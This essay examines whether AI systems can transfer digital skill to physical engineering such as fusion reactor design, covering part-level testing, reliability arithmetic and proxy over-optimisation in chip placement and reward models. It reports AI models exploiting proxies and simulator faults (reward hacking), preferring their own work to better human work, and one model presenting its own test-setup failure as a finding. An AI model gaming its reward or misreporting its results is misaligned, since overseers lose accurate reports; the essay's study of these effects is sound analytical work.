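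Individuals are already trying general pretrained models on engineering design. Svensson (2026), in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, asked for a synthesiser module made from parts that a manufacturer could obtain, and had a complete design after some back and forth. The model based the module on an existing processor board instead of designing a new one. Most engineers would approve of that choice, but fusion designers can't do the same for a reactor wall, because there is no proven one to buy.

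### What the literature leaves out

Engineers publish their successes more often than their failures, so a model trained on publications overestimates success rates. For example, a new kind of seal might work for ten of the 100 teams that try it. If eight of those ten teams publish their results but only nine of the other 90 do, the literature will show a success rate of 47% instead of 10%. A model could correct for this given the share of failures that go unreported, but that share is hard to infer from the published reports.

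Some knowledge is never written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. None of them succeeded using published articles alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, and some of what they learned was knowledge that nobody had realised was important. A language model learns from the articles without that contact, so it can miss the same knowledge.

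Companies could fill part of this gap by giving a model their internal records. A fusion company could supply its records of weld inspections, rejected parts and abandoned designs, much as Karagözlü and colleagues gave a language model the operators' notes from DIII-D. This within-task learning would need no retraining, but the model could learn only what somebody wrote down.

Lee argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that current models have a basic weakness, which is that they can pick up implicit knowledge only while their weights are changing. Human scientists pick it up all the time, including during experiments. Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he had never published, and it correctly named him as the author but couldn't explain how it knew. Training had given it implicit knowledge of his prose.

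The robot that learned to pour partly answers Lee, because its notes captured something that people normally learn by feel. But those notes consisted of a few control settings, such as how early to stop pouring. An experienced machinist who can hear that a cutting tool is about to fail would have a harder time writing down how they can tell. Sensors could record the sound, though, and a smaller model could learn from the recordings even if the language model's weights stayed frozen.

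### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Skill at tasks whose results can be checked has carried over to some physical tasks. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do.

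The results are less encouraging when nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and marks them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that called for judgement.

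Three weeks later, Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

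Reusing existing ideas is often useful in engineering, as it was with the synthesiser, but it becomes a problem when no existing idea is good enough. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 AI research studies by autonomous agents, of which 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers. The agents' work was more rigorous, though, and a team building its fifth gas turbine might accept less novelty in exchange for more rigour.

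Relying on a first attempt is worse in engineering than in research, because a factory may spend two years building a weak design, while an analyst can redo a weak chart the same afternoon. Yet Fable 5.2 did revise its circuit boards without being asked. On the speakerphone, it moved signals to different pins on two chips so that the tracks under the touch controls wouldn't cross. It may have revised the board more readily than a mediocre research plan because crossed tracks are an obvious fault and such a plan has none. If so, models will revise the parts of a fusion device that a program can check and leave the rest as first drafts.

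Research and engineering are most alike when it comes to interpreting test results. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the answer length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An AI that similarly mistook a problem with the test for a problem with a rocket engine could redesign a good pump because of a faulty pressure sensor.

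No simple rule prevents such mistakes. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on training with rewards that a program can check, gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, but it didn't exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit. An engineer can usually find the cause of an odd measurement faster than an astronomer, by replacing the sensor and running the pump again, provided the first test didn't destroy the pump.

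Another risk is that an AI gives up on a good idea too early. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents whose two AI papers were rejected had proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but dropped those directions because of poor or synthetic data. An AI engineer could easily abandon a good reactor concept in the same way after a crude simulation gave a bad result. More self-criticism might not help much. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside review tools.

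### Measuring the transfer

An experiment with devices cheap enough to build in large numbers could measure how well digital training carries over to hardware. Researchers would take several copies of one pretrained model and give each a different amount of training on checkable engineering tasks, such as routing circuit boards or passing simulated stress tests. Each copy would then design the same set of pumps, gearboxes and antennas. Engineers would build and test all the designs without knowing which copy had produced each one.

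The share of first builds that work would measure the model's prior. If more digital training raised that share from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need to build nearly 100 devices per copy of the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $500 a device, comparing two copies would cost about $100,000.

Later builds would measure within-task learning. Each copy would get the test report and three more attempts at each device, while a control group would get the same number of attempts but be told only whether the device passed. Comparing the two groups would show whether the reports helped or whether any improvement came only from having four attempts instead of one.

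Existing benchmarks could supply the digital scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. The devices should also range from those with thousands of published designs to those with almost none. If the benefit of digital training shrank quickly as published designs became scarcer, that would suggest it will help little with fusion.

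Nobody can build 100 tokamaks for such a study, but researchers could use a finished, unpublished project instead. As in the study of the two AI papers, they could give an agent the project's brief and early test reports, then ask it to choose the next test and predict the result. If the agent chose the same test as the engineers, the researchers could mark its prediction without building anything, but they would have to run any other test to find out whether it was a better choice.

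## Testing parts before the whole machine

Engineers often get a new machine to work the first time they switch on the whole thing. They rely on physics that earlier machines have confirmed, and they add safety margins, such as using a beam rated for ten tonnes where the load will never exceed five. They also test in stages, first samples of material, then single components, then subsystems such as a pump with its motor and pipes, and finally the whole machine. Each stage usually costs more than the last, so they try to find each fault at the cheapest stage that can reveal it.

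Testing parts separately could give an AI system many cheap results instead of one rare one. Suppose a machine needs ten working parts, and each new part design has a 50% chance of working. Only one complete machine in 1,024 would work, so each pass-or-fail test of a complete machine would give about 0.01 bits of information. Testing the ten parts separately would give 10 bits and show which parts to redesign. The team would need about 20 part tests on average to get ten working parts, compared with about 1,000 complete machines if it had to redesign all ten parts after every failure.

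### Multiplying the parts' reliabilities

If a machine needs all n of its parts and they fail independently, its reliability is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a machine needs all ten of its parts to work, and each part works 99% of the time, the machine works about 90% of the time. If each part works only 90% of the time, the machine works 35% of the time. With a hundred parts that each work 99% of the time, it works 37% of the time.

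By the same formula, a team can test the parts instead of the whole machine. To show with 95% confidence that R is at least 90%, the team would need 29 complete machines to work in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Testing 29 copies of each part separately without a failure is equally good evidence, because the chance of that is also R²⁹. The team doesn't have to assemble a machine, and a failure destroys only one part.

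If a machine needs ten parts and each fails 1% of the time, the machine fails at most 10% of the time because of those parts, even if they tend to fail together. Shared causes of failure matter much more for backups. With two pumps that each work 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time if they fail independently, but only 90% if they always fail together, for example because of dirty fuel.

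The calculation greatly overestimates reliability when every part works alone but the parts don't work together. Ten parts make 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of an unforeseen conflict, the machine's reliability would drop from 90% to 58%. A hundred parts make 4,950 pairs. Most pairs in a real machine never affect each other, but the engineers have to know which ones do.

### A telescope that nobody could test whole

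The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself about a million miles from Earth, where no crew could repair it. Its engineers counted 344 single-point failures, which are items whose failure alone could end the mission. These involved 178 release devices, each of which lets go of its load when a current breaks a fuse wire. Kalia, Evans and colleagues put the reliability of each device at 0.9994 to 0.9996 in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*. If all 178 had to work and failures were independent, the chance that they would all work was between 90% and 93%.

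The supplier had given a higher reliability without using test or field data. For the new estimate, engineers went through the assembly of a device step by step. They estimated how often a worker would introduce a defect at each step and how often later inspections would miss it. They then multiplied the reliabilities of all the steps, applying the same product formula within a single part.

No vacuum chamber was large enough for the unfolded telescope, and no test on the ground could remove gravity. NASA tested the mirrors and instruments in a chamber in Houston, while the contractor practised unfolding the sunshield in California. None of the unfolding tests went entirely to plan. In December 2020, NASA asked Leitner and Hyde, two of its engineers from outside the project, to assess the remaining risk, including whether to repeat the unfolding test.

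They advised against another test. Gravity might pull tight a cable that would hang slack in space, so even a perfect test could give a misleading result. The sunshield's material also broke down with repeated folding, and testing again would probably have added more risk than it removed. They estimated a 0.1% to 2% chance that an overlooked interaction would cause the mission to fail.

Every mechanism worked, and the telescope finished unfolding in January 2022. One success isn't enough to tell whether the chance of the whole sequence working was 90% or 99%. But it is good evidence that the individual parts were far more than 99% reliable, because if each of the 344 items had independently had a 99% chance of working, all of them would have worked only about 3% of the time.

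Part-level testing had found faults. Vibration tests shook loose dozens of the sunshield's screws, and a release device failed in late 2019, after which its maker redesigned it. According to Kalia and colleagues, an independent review in 2018 found that human errors, including the loose screws, had cost the programme $600 million and delayed it by 18 months.

### An engine that needed thousands of tests

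Part-level testing was much less successful for the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. The design of its injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber, drew on experience with a smaller engine. In 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests, in 1959 and 1960, pressure waves in the chamber grew until they exceeded its normal pressure, and they burned the injector's face.

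This problem, known as combustion instability, can occur even when no part is faulty, because the burning fuel adds energy to pressure waves at the chamber's natural frequencies, and the waves change how the fuel burns. Spraying water through an injector on a bench could show whether its holes were straight, but it couldn't reproduce that feedback loop.

Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, count about 3,200 full-scale tests in all. The often-quoted figure of 2,000 covers only Project First, the main effort to cure the instability, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966 and averaged nearly ten tests a week. The engineers tried 14 injector patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, the metal walls that divide the injector's face into compartments. More than 90% of the tests went into refining one family of designs.

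Smaller-scale tests helped narrow the search, but none could replace firing the full-size engine. One rig had transparent walls, so engineers could watch the combustion, but it ran at less than half the F-1's pressure. Another reproduced a slice of the chamber at close to full pressure. Tests on a smaller engine, the H-1, confirmed that larger fuel holes improved stability.

The engineers also learned more from each firing by setting off a small explosive charge inside the running engine and measuring how long the pressure waves took to die away. They no longer had to wait for an instability to start by chance, and every test gave them a number instead of a pass or a fail. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines later flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without combustion instability. That record alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 95% of engines of that design would be stable,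 so the explosive tests are better evidence of stability.

An AI system could have learned a lot from 2,000 firings of the F-1 engine. A fusion programme could study a similar problem in thousands of shots only if the fix were a change of settings rather than a new part, like the F-1's injector.

### Defects that tests found late

Part-level tests could find the faulty cooling pipes that set ITER back by about three years. Engineers found the leaks in late 2021, when they tested a thermal-shield component with helium. The component had arrived a year and a half earlier, according to ITER's *Key components to be repaired*. Crews still lowered the first module into the pit before the investigation was complete, so they later had to take it out.

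A simple leak test would have passed most of the bad pipes. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues report in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that all three leaks were in about one kilometre of pipe around the vessel's ports. The other 23 kilometres or so didn't leak, but engineers found shallow cracks in samples of it too, mostly less than 0.3 millimetres deep. Because of these cracks, the pipes might fail later, when nobody could reach them.

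The misshapen vessel sections were a different kind of fault. Workers welded four segments together to make each section, and the heat distorted it. The automatic tools meant to join one section to the next would have hit the metal. Testing an unwelded segment couldn't have revealed the distortion, but a trial weld between full-size segments might have.

The engineers also tested the repairs in stages. They practised adding metal on small test pieces and tried out the milling machines on mock-ups before working on the vessel. Even so, some thermal-shield panels began to corrode on the way to the repair shop, because their silver coating was thinner than specified and was exposed to humid air at a port. The engineers removed the silver and polished the steel underneath, which reflects heat almost as well as silver.

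### The case for SPARC and ARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is developing SPARC in similar stages, starting with the magnets because they were its greatest technical doubt. In September 2021, a prototype built with MIT reached 20 tesla, a record for a large magnet of its kind, according to MIT News. A prototype of a second type passed its test in 2024, and the company has since tested 13 production magnets for the main ring, with nearly identical results, as Shankland reports. Nuclear Engineering International's *SPARC magnet technology validated* reports that an independent panel for the US Department of Energy confirmed the results of a magnet test. CFS still has to test the complete ring, because a magnet tested alone isn't subject to the forces from its neighbours.

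The company argues that SPARC will produce net energy mainly because the design has margin. It designed the machine for a Q (fusion power divided by external heating) above 10 and needs only a Q above 1. The designers calculate that Q would stay above 1 even with a 30% shortfall in confinement. Shankland also says the machine could reach net energy either with the magnets at full strength and a less demanding plasma or with the magnets at lower strength and a hotter plasma edge.

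CFS has an interest in this forecast because it is still raising money. Independent checks are harder to find. Di Vita (2022), of the University of Genoa, writes in *On the thermodynamics of SPARC plasma and its role in reducing uncertainties* that such an assessment is difficult because of uncertainty about how energy moves through the plasma.

In June 2026, physicists from Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and several universities published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC, the power plant the company plans to build next. Two thirds of the 58 co-authors work outside the company, according to its *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant*, but they are its collaborators. The papers mostly leave out the engineering. The table combines their claims with answers four CFS physicists gave to the public in *Four CFS physicists answer your burning questions about our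 ARC power plant*.

| Question about ARC | Present basis | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the plasma stay stable? | Pressure is less than half of one main stability limit | Confirmation on SPARC |
| How much fusion power will it produce? | Simulations give roughly 1.1 gigawatts | SPARC data to narrow the range |
| Can it survive disruptions? | Models, and gas injection tested on older tokamaks | SPARC data at high plasma current |
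| Can it get rid of the heat? | Models and results from older tokamaks | SPARC data at high power |
| Can it breed tritium fuel? | Separate research | A test outside SPARC, which has no breeding equipment |
| Can it run for 15 minutes at a time? | Theory and other machines | SPARC's pulses last only about 10 seconds |

*Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* reports power predictions ranging from about 900 to 1,300 megawatts, with the more detailed models generally at the lower end.

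SPARC should be a good test of the disruptions ARC will face. Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues (2026), in *ARC disruption physics and strategy*, predict that disruption loads on ARC will be within a factor of two of those on SPARC. They want ARC to withstand one disruption a day, as long as its safety systems reduce the loads. If those systems worked 99% of the time, they would still fail nearly four times a year in a plant with daily disruptions. Showing that they work even that often would take 299 disruptions without a failure, which would be hard to achieve on SPARC.

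The most detailed outside criticism comes from Allen Boozer, a plasma physicist at Columbia University. In *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025), he argues that a tokamak could demonstrate ignition in a ten-second pulse that ended in a survivable disruption. A power plant also needs disruptions to be rare and mild enough that operators don't have to keep replacing its internal parts. He points out that a standard measure of fusion performance has tended to fall in tokamaks as pulses approach about ten seconds, and asks whether CFS should use SPARC to settle the matter before finalizing ARC's design.

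SPARC may be poorly suited to settling it, because it has no active cooling and its pulses last only about ten seconds. CFS replies that heat stays in the plasma for only about 0.8 seconds, so ten seconds is long enough to address the main physics risks, though it accepts that data from longer pulses would help. Boozer isn't a neutral judge of tokamaks either, because modern stellarators, a rival type of fusion machine, depend on mathematics he developed. A paper in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* also disputes his analysis of disruptions.

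Other outside views are mixed. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' (CFS) *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* reports that a Department of Energy panel of 14 independent experts reviewed ARC's early design and that the department approved the milestone. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Becoulet, says no fusion plant will connect to a grid in the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, which cites the Financial Times. CFS is aiming to connect one in the early 2030s. These doubts are mostly about a working power plant, and SPARC could reach net energy even if they are correct.

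### Which problems break into parts

Engineers can test a machine's parts separately when they can work out what the rest of the machine will do to each part and reproduce it on a test rig. They could do this for Webb's release devices because they knew the current and load each one would face. They can also do it for most pumps, valves and welds, and for a fusion magnet, apart from the forces between neighbouring magnets. Tritium breeding should be partly testable this way, since a neutron source can irradiate a small sample of the breeding material, but a sample can't show whether a whole plant will recover enough fuel.

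Testing parts separately fails when a part helps create the conditions it has to survive. The F-1's injector fed the pressure waves that disturbed its own flame. A power plant's plasma will also help create its own conditions, because fusion will supply most of the heat that keeps fusion going. Heat exhaust is similarly difficult to test, because the gas that cools the plasma's edge can degrade the core's performance if it gets in. Engineers therefore have to test a hot core and a cool edge together. For problems like these, the best available substitute is a smaller complete machine, such as SPARC.

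An AI system could therefore learn much of general engineering skill from tests of individual parts, especially since the results carry over between projects. Learning why a weld cracked can help with a rocket as well as a tokamak. The system could collect thousands of such results in the time it takes to build one fusion device, but rewarding it for them could teach it to improve the parts' scores in ways that make the whole machine worse.

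Part-level tests are much worse at teaching an AI system how to divide a machine into parts. That requires deciding what load, temperature and vibration each part must withstand, and which parts can affect each other. If the specification for a pump leaves out vibration from the engine next to it, the pump will pass its test and then fail in the machine. Only a test that runs the two together can reveal the mistake.

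## What happens when substitute measures become the target

Part tests, simulators and rough estimates give an AI system more scores to learn from, but each scores a design by a proxy metric, a cheap measure used in place of the result people want. Training by reward needs far more scores than real trials can supply, so a programme that trains this way has little choice but to use proxies.

Training then raises the score, whether or not the machine gets better. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Part of this effect is statistical and appears even when the proxy is quite good.

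### Picking the best score also picks the errors

Let V be a design's true quality and X the proxy's error, so that its score is

U = V + X

Suppose true quality V and error X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then contribute equally to the variation in scores, and a design's true quality is on average half its score.

The best-scoring of 1,000 designs has a score of about 4.6 but a true quality of about 2.3. It scored highest partly because it was good and partly because a large error raised its score. The best-scoring of a million designs has a score of about 6.9 and a true quality of about 3.4. The larger search was still worth doing because it found a better design, but the gap between score and quality grew from about 2.3 to 3.4.

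This relatively happy result depends on the errors being normal, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If the errors have a heavy tail, very large ones turn up much more often, and a big enough search will find them. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones that have the same standard deviation. (They follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which errors ten times as large are roughly a thousand times rarer.)

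| Designs searched | Best score, normal errors | Its true quality | Best score, heavy-tailed errors | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

When the errors in a substitute measure are heavy-tailed, searching a thousand times as many designs makes the top-scoring design worse, and the top scorer among a million is hardly better than a design picked at random.

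Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of designs scoring above a threshold falls back to that of a random design as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail, average quality keeps rising. The paper is mainly about language models, which trainers often penalise for straying too far from their original behaviour. This penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave normally almost all the time and still get a huge average score from a rare, enormous error.

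The two learned reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. A simulator could easily have heavier ones. If it divides by a number close to zero, it can calculate an almost unlimited energy gain.

Capping the score helps a lot. In the heavy-tailed example with a million designs, if the engineers treat every score above 3 as a 3, about 16,000 designs tie for first place, and one picked from them at random is worth about 1.3 instead of 0.06. Sometimes there is an obvious physical limit to use as the cap. For example, a generator can't release more energy than its fuel contains.

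### Luck, unfamiliar designs and faulty simulators

Scores also go wrong for different reasons, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

The errors in the calculation above are due to chance, which may also have contributed to NIF's record shot of August 2021, which researchers there struggled to repeat. A record is the best of many shots, so this one probably had an unusually good target and laser pulse as well as a good design. Repeating a test exposes this kind of error.

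Repetition doesn't help when a search has moved to designs unlike those used to build the proxy. Chen and Han (*PPAPlace*, 2026) trained a surrogate model to predict a chip's timing from its layout. They then moved the chip's components in small steps, each in the direction that improved the prediction. On one circuit, the worst timing violation fell from 82% to 76% of a standard layout's over the first 20 steps. It rose again after step 22 because the layout had moved outside the range of the training data.

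A search can also exploit an outright fault in a simulator. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement. But some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the numerical errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Rerunning the simulation would have given the same wrong answer, though a shorter time step might have revealed the problem. An AI that designs turbine blades in a fluid simulator could exploit the same kind of fault, which would be less obvious in a blade than in a twitching creature.

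Even a physical test can be a bad proxy if it is too narrow. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used evolution to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and scored every candidate in one corner of a real programmable chip. The winning circuit worked there, but it relied on some cells that had no wired path to the output. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip, which the scoring had not covered.

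### Shorter wires and slower chips

Chip layout provides the best evidence on proxies in engineering because researchers can calculate both a quick proxy score and something close to the real result for hundreds of designs.

A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, most of them memories, along with hundreds of thousands of small cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Nobody knows how good a placement is until software has positioned the small cells, laid out the clock and routed every wire. In Chen and Han's tests, this took an average of 3.7 hours per layout. According to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the preprint that introduced Google's method, reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples and ideally a reward for each within a few milliseconds. At 3.7 hours each, running 100,000 layouts one at a time would take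 42 years.

Google's method therefore rewards a policy for reducing a weighted sum of three quick estimates: wirelength, congestion (how crowded the wiring will be) and density. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) gives the same reason for using wirelength and congestion. The usual wirelength estimate is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around all the points a wire has to connect.

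The substitute measure predicts the length of a chip's finished wiring very well, but the chip's speed depends on its slowest signal, not its total wire length. A program can improve its score while making the chip slower, by shortening thousands of wires that don't affect speed and lengthening one that does.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. They ran layouts from six AI-based programs through the whole design process, using the 20 circuits in their benchmark, ChiPBench. The table gives the macro-placement results relative to those of OpenROAD, a free design tool, which are set to 1.00. Lower is better. A timing violation is the amount by which a signal arrives too late.

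| Program | Wirelength between macros | Wirelength estimate | Worst timing violation | Total timing violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

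All six methods had a larger worst-case timing violation than OpenROAD. AutoDMP had the best wirelength estimate of the six but the worst timing, while MaskPlace had the best timing despite having by far the longest wires. In the design of one processor core, AutoDMP cut the final wirelength by 17%, but the slowest signal was almost twice as late. The design software had added fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires.

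The benchmark didn't include Google's method. The benchmark's final results come from design software rather than manufactured chips, so they are also proxies, though much better ones.

Better proxies don't necessarily require many more resources. Chen and Han made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and compared how the layouts ranked at each stage of the process with their final ranking by worst timing violation. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

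| Stage at which timing or wirelength is measured | Rank correlation with final timing | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength estimate | −0.03 | Under 0.01 |
| Before the clock is laid out | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| After the clock is laid out | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| After rough routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| After detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 |

Twelve minutes of computing recovers most of the final ranking, in about a twentieth of the full computing time. The wirelength estimate ranked the layouts no better than chance. This test may slightly understate its usefulness, because all 200 layouts came from one good placement program, and a proxy that can't rank good layouts may still tell a good one from a terrible one.

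### Google's method and its critics

Google researchers claimed in Nature in 2021 that their method could produce, in under six hours, chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. People have argued about the claim ever since. Markov concluded in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the method lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique based on random changes. He drew partly on tests by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023).

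Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that those tests had severely weakened the method. They said the testers had skipped pretraining, in which the method learns from earlier chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and worked with old chip technology. The reply also describes a blind comparison on 20 blocks of Google's AI chips (TPUs), in which engineers ranked layouts by their final metrics. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. By then, Google had used the method's layouts in three TPU generations. Nature investigated the complaints and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

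The critics then redid their work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, using Google's released pretrained model, 256 data-collection processes, twice the recommended training and some circuits in more modern technology. Simulated annealing still reached a lower proxy cost than the pretrained model in six of nine cases, and on one large design it used about a twenty-fourth of the computing. But the pretrained model had smaller total timing violations in six of the nine cases, so a lower proxy cost often didn't mean better timing.

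Among six layouts for one version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor, the one produced by simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost but the worst total timing violations. A human expert's layout had the highest proxy cost but the best timing. A policy trained to minimize that proxy cost would have learned to avoid the expert's layout.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the correlation over 30 layouts of a smaller processor. The layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter final wiring in about 70% of pairs, but smaller total timing violations in only about 55% (guessing would give 50%). Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this study because it left out layouts with a high proxy cost, and had argued that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. Leaving out bad layouts does make a proxy look worse, but a good optimiser mostly compares good layouts, so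 the correlation among those matters most.

Small samples can make a proxy look better or worse than it is. The updated assessment also lists nine repeat runs of Google's method on the same small processor. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the run with the lower proxy cost also had smaller total timing violations, so anyone who checked only those nine runs would have thought the proxy was excellent.

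The dispute continues. Communications of the ACM quotes another critic, Madden, asking why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks itself. Google has now used Goldie and Mirhoseini's earlier method in four TPU generations, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Both sides have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini have left Google to found Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $300 million to design chips with AI, and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

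The public tests are strong evidence that the proxy is a poor guide to timing and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to lower it. The TPU layouts are evidence that a mediocre proxy can still be useful for generating candidates if people check them properly before manufacture. Google's chip engineers took a long time to trust the method, and the blind comparison ranked layouts by their final metrics. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* likewise finds that chip designers are adopting AI where they have robust ways to evaluate its work.

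### What counts as a good plasma

Fusion researchers can't measure the economic output of a power plant that doesn't exist, so they also use proxies. In their simulations of DIII-D, Chung and colleagues used normalised plasma pressure, which compares the pressure of the plasma with the energy of the magnetic field. As a proxy for stability, they used a quantity calculated from how the plasma's energy responds to small disturbances. The reward was ten times the normalised pressure plus 100 times the stability measure.

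Chung and colleagues chose those weights to make the two parts of the objective about equal in size, not to reflect a known value of stability. More power from the heating beams made the simulated plasma more stable but lowered its normalised pressure, so with other weights the optimiser would have recommended a different beam power. The researchers left open which weighting would be best for a real plasma over a longer time.

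Normalised pressure is a sensible target for operators who can't change their magnets, but it could be a terrible one for an AI that designs the machine. A design can improve this ratio by weakening the magnetic field instead of raising the pressure. But fusion power depends on the pressure itself, and at a given ratio, halving the field would cut the power from each cubic metre of plasma to roughly a sixteenth. The measure also leaves out how long the walls last and how often the plant has to stop for repairs.

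It is just as easy to achieve stability in the wrong way, by weakening the plasma. Sonker and colleagues point out that earlier controllers prevented tearing by reducing beam power, which lowers the plasma's energy. Their own proxy was the time until tearing began, which an optimiser with full control of DIII-D could have maximised by producing a weak plasma. This wasn't possible in their experiment because people had set the target pressure in advance and the optimiser controlled only the microwave heating.

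### Where the true score peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the clearest measurements of over-optimisation, which come from language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge millions of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

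The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the best score, the true reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's typical output (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero, its starting value, at twice that distance. If it peaked when choosing the best of about 150 answers, the formula predicts that it would reach zero when choosing the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, whose formula includes a logarithm. Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

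DeepSeek ran into the same problem in full-scale training. It avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code because the model being trained can exploit them too easily over a long training run. In a later stage it used a learned model of people's preferences, but only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

In 2025 Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied training in which people repeatedly collect new judgements on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model. Over-optimisation usually shrank from one round to the next, but so did the gains in performance. An engineering programme could do the equivalent by building some of the AI's latest designs in every round and retraining the surrogate on the results.

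Chen and Han's chip experiments show the same pattern on a small scale. As they gave the surrogate more weight during placement, the worst timing violation on one circuit fell from 92% to 87% and then 82% of the standard layout's. When they increased the weight another fivefold, the violation rose to 90%.

### Making a proxy safer

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but it requires knowing when true performance peaks. Chen and Han could find the peak because routing a layout takes minutes. A fusion programme would have to guess, or stop as soon as a design looks unlike anything in the surrogate's training data. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for straying from its original behaviour had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping early.

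Another remedy penalises uncertainty. If a surrogate gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ, the score becomes

score = μ − kσ

where k sets the size of the penalty. Bayesian optimisation uses nearly the same formula with a plus sign. Suppose one design has a prediction of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and another has 8 with an uncertainty of 1. With k = 1, the first scores 6 and the second 7, so the second is the safer one to build. With the sign reversed, the first scores 14 and the second 9, so the first is the better one to test. An engineer who mixes up the two purposes will build the gambles and test the certainties.

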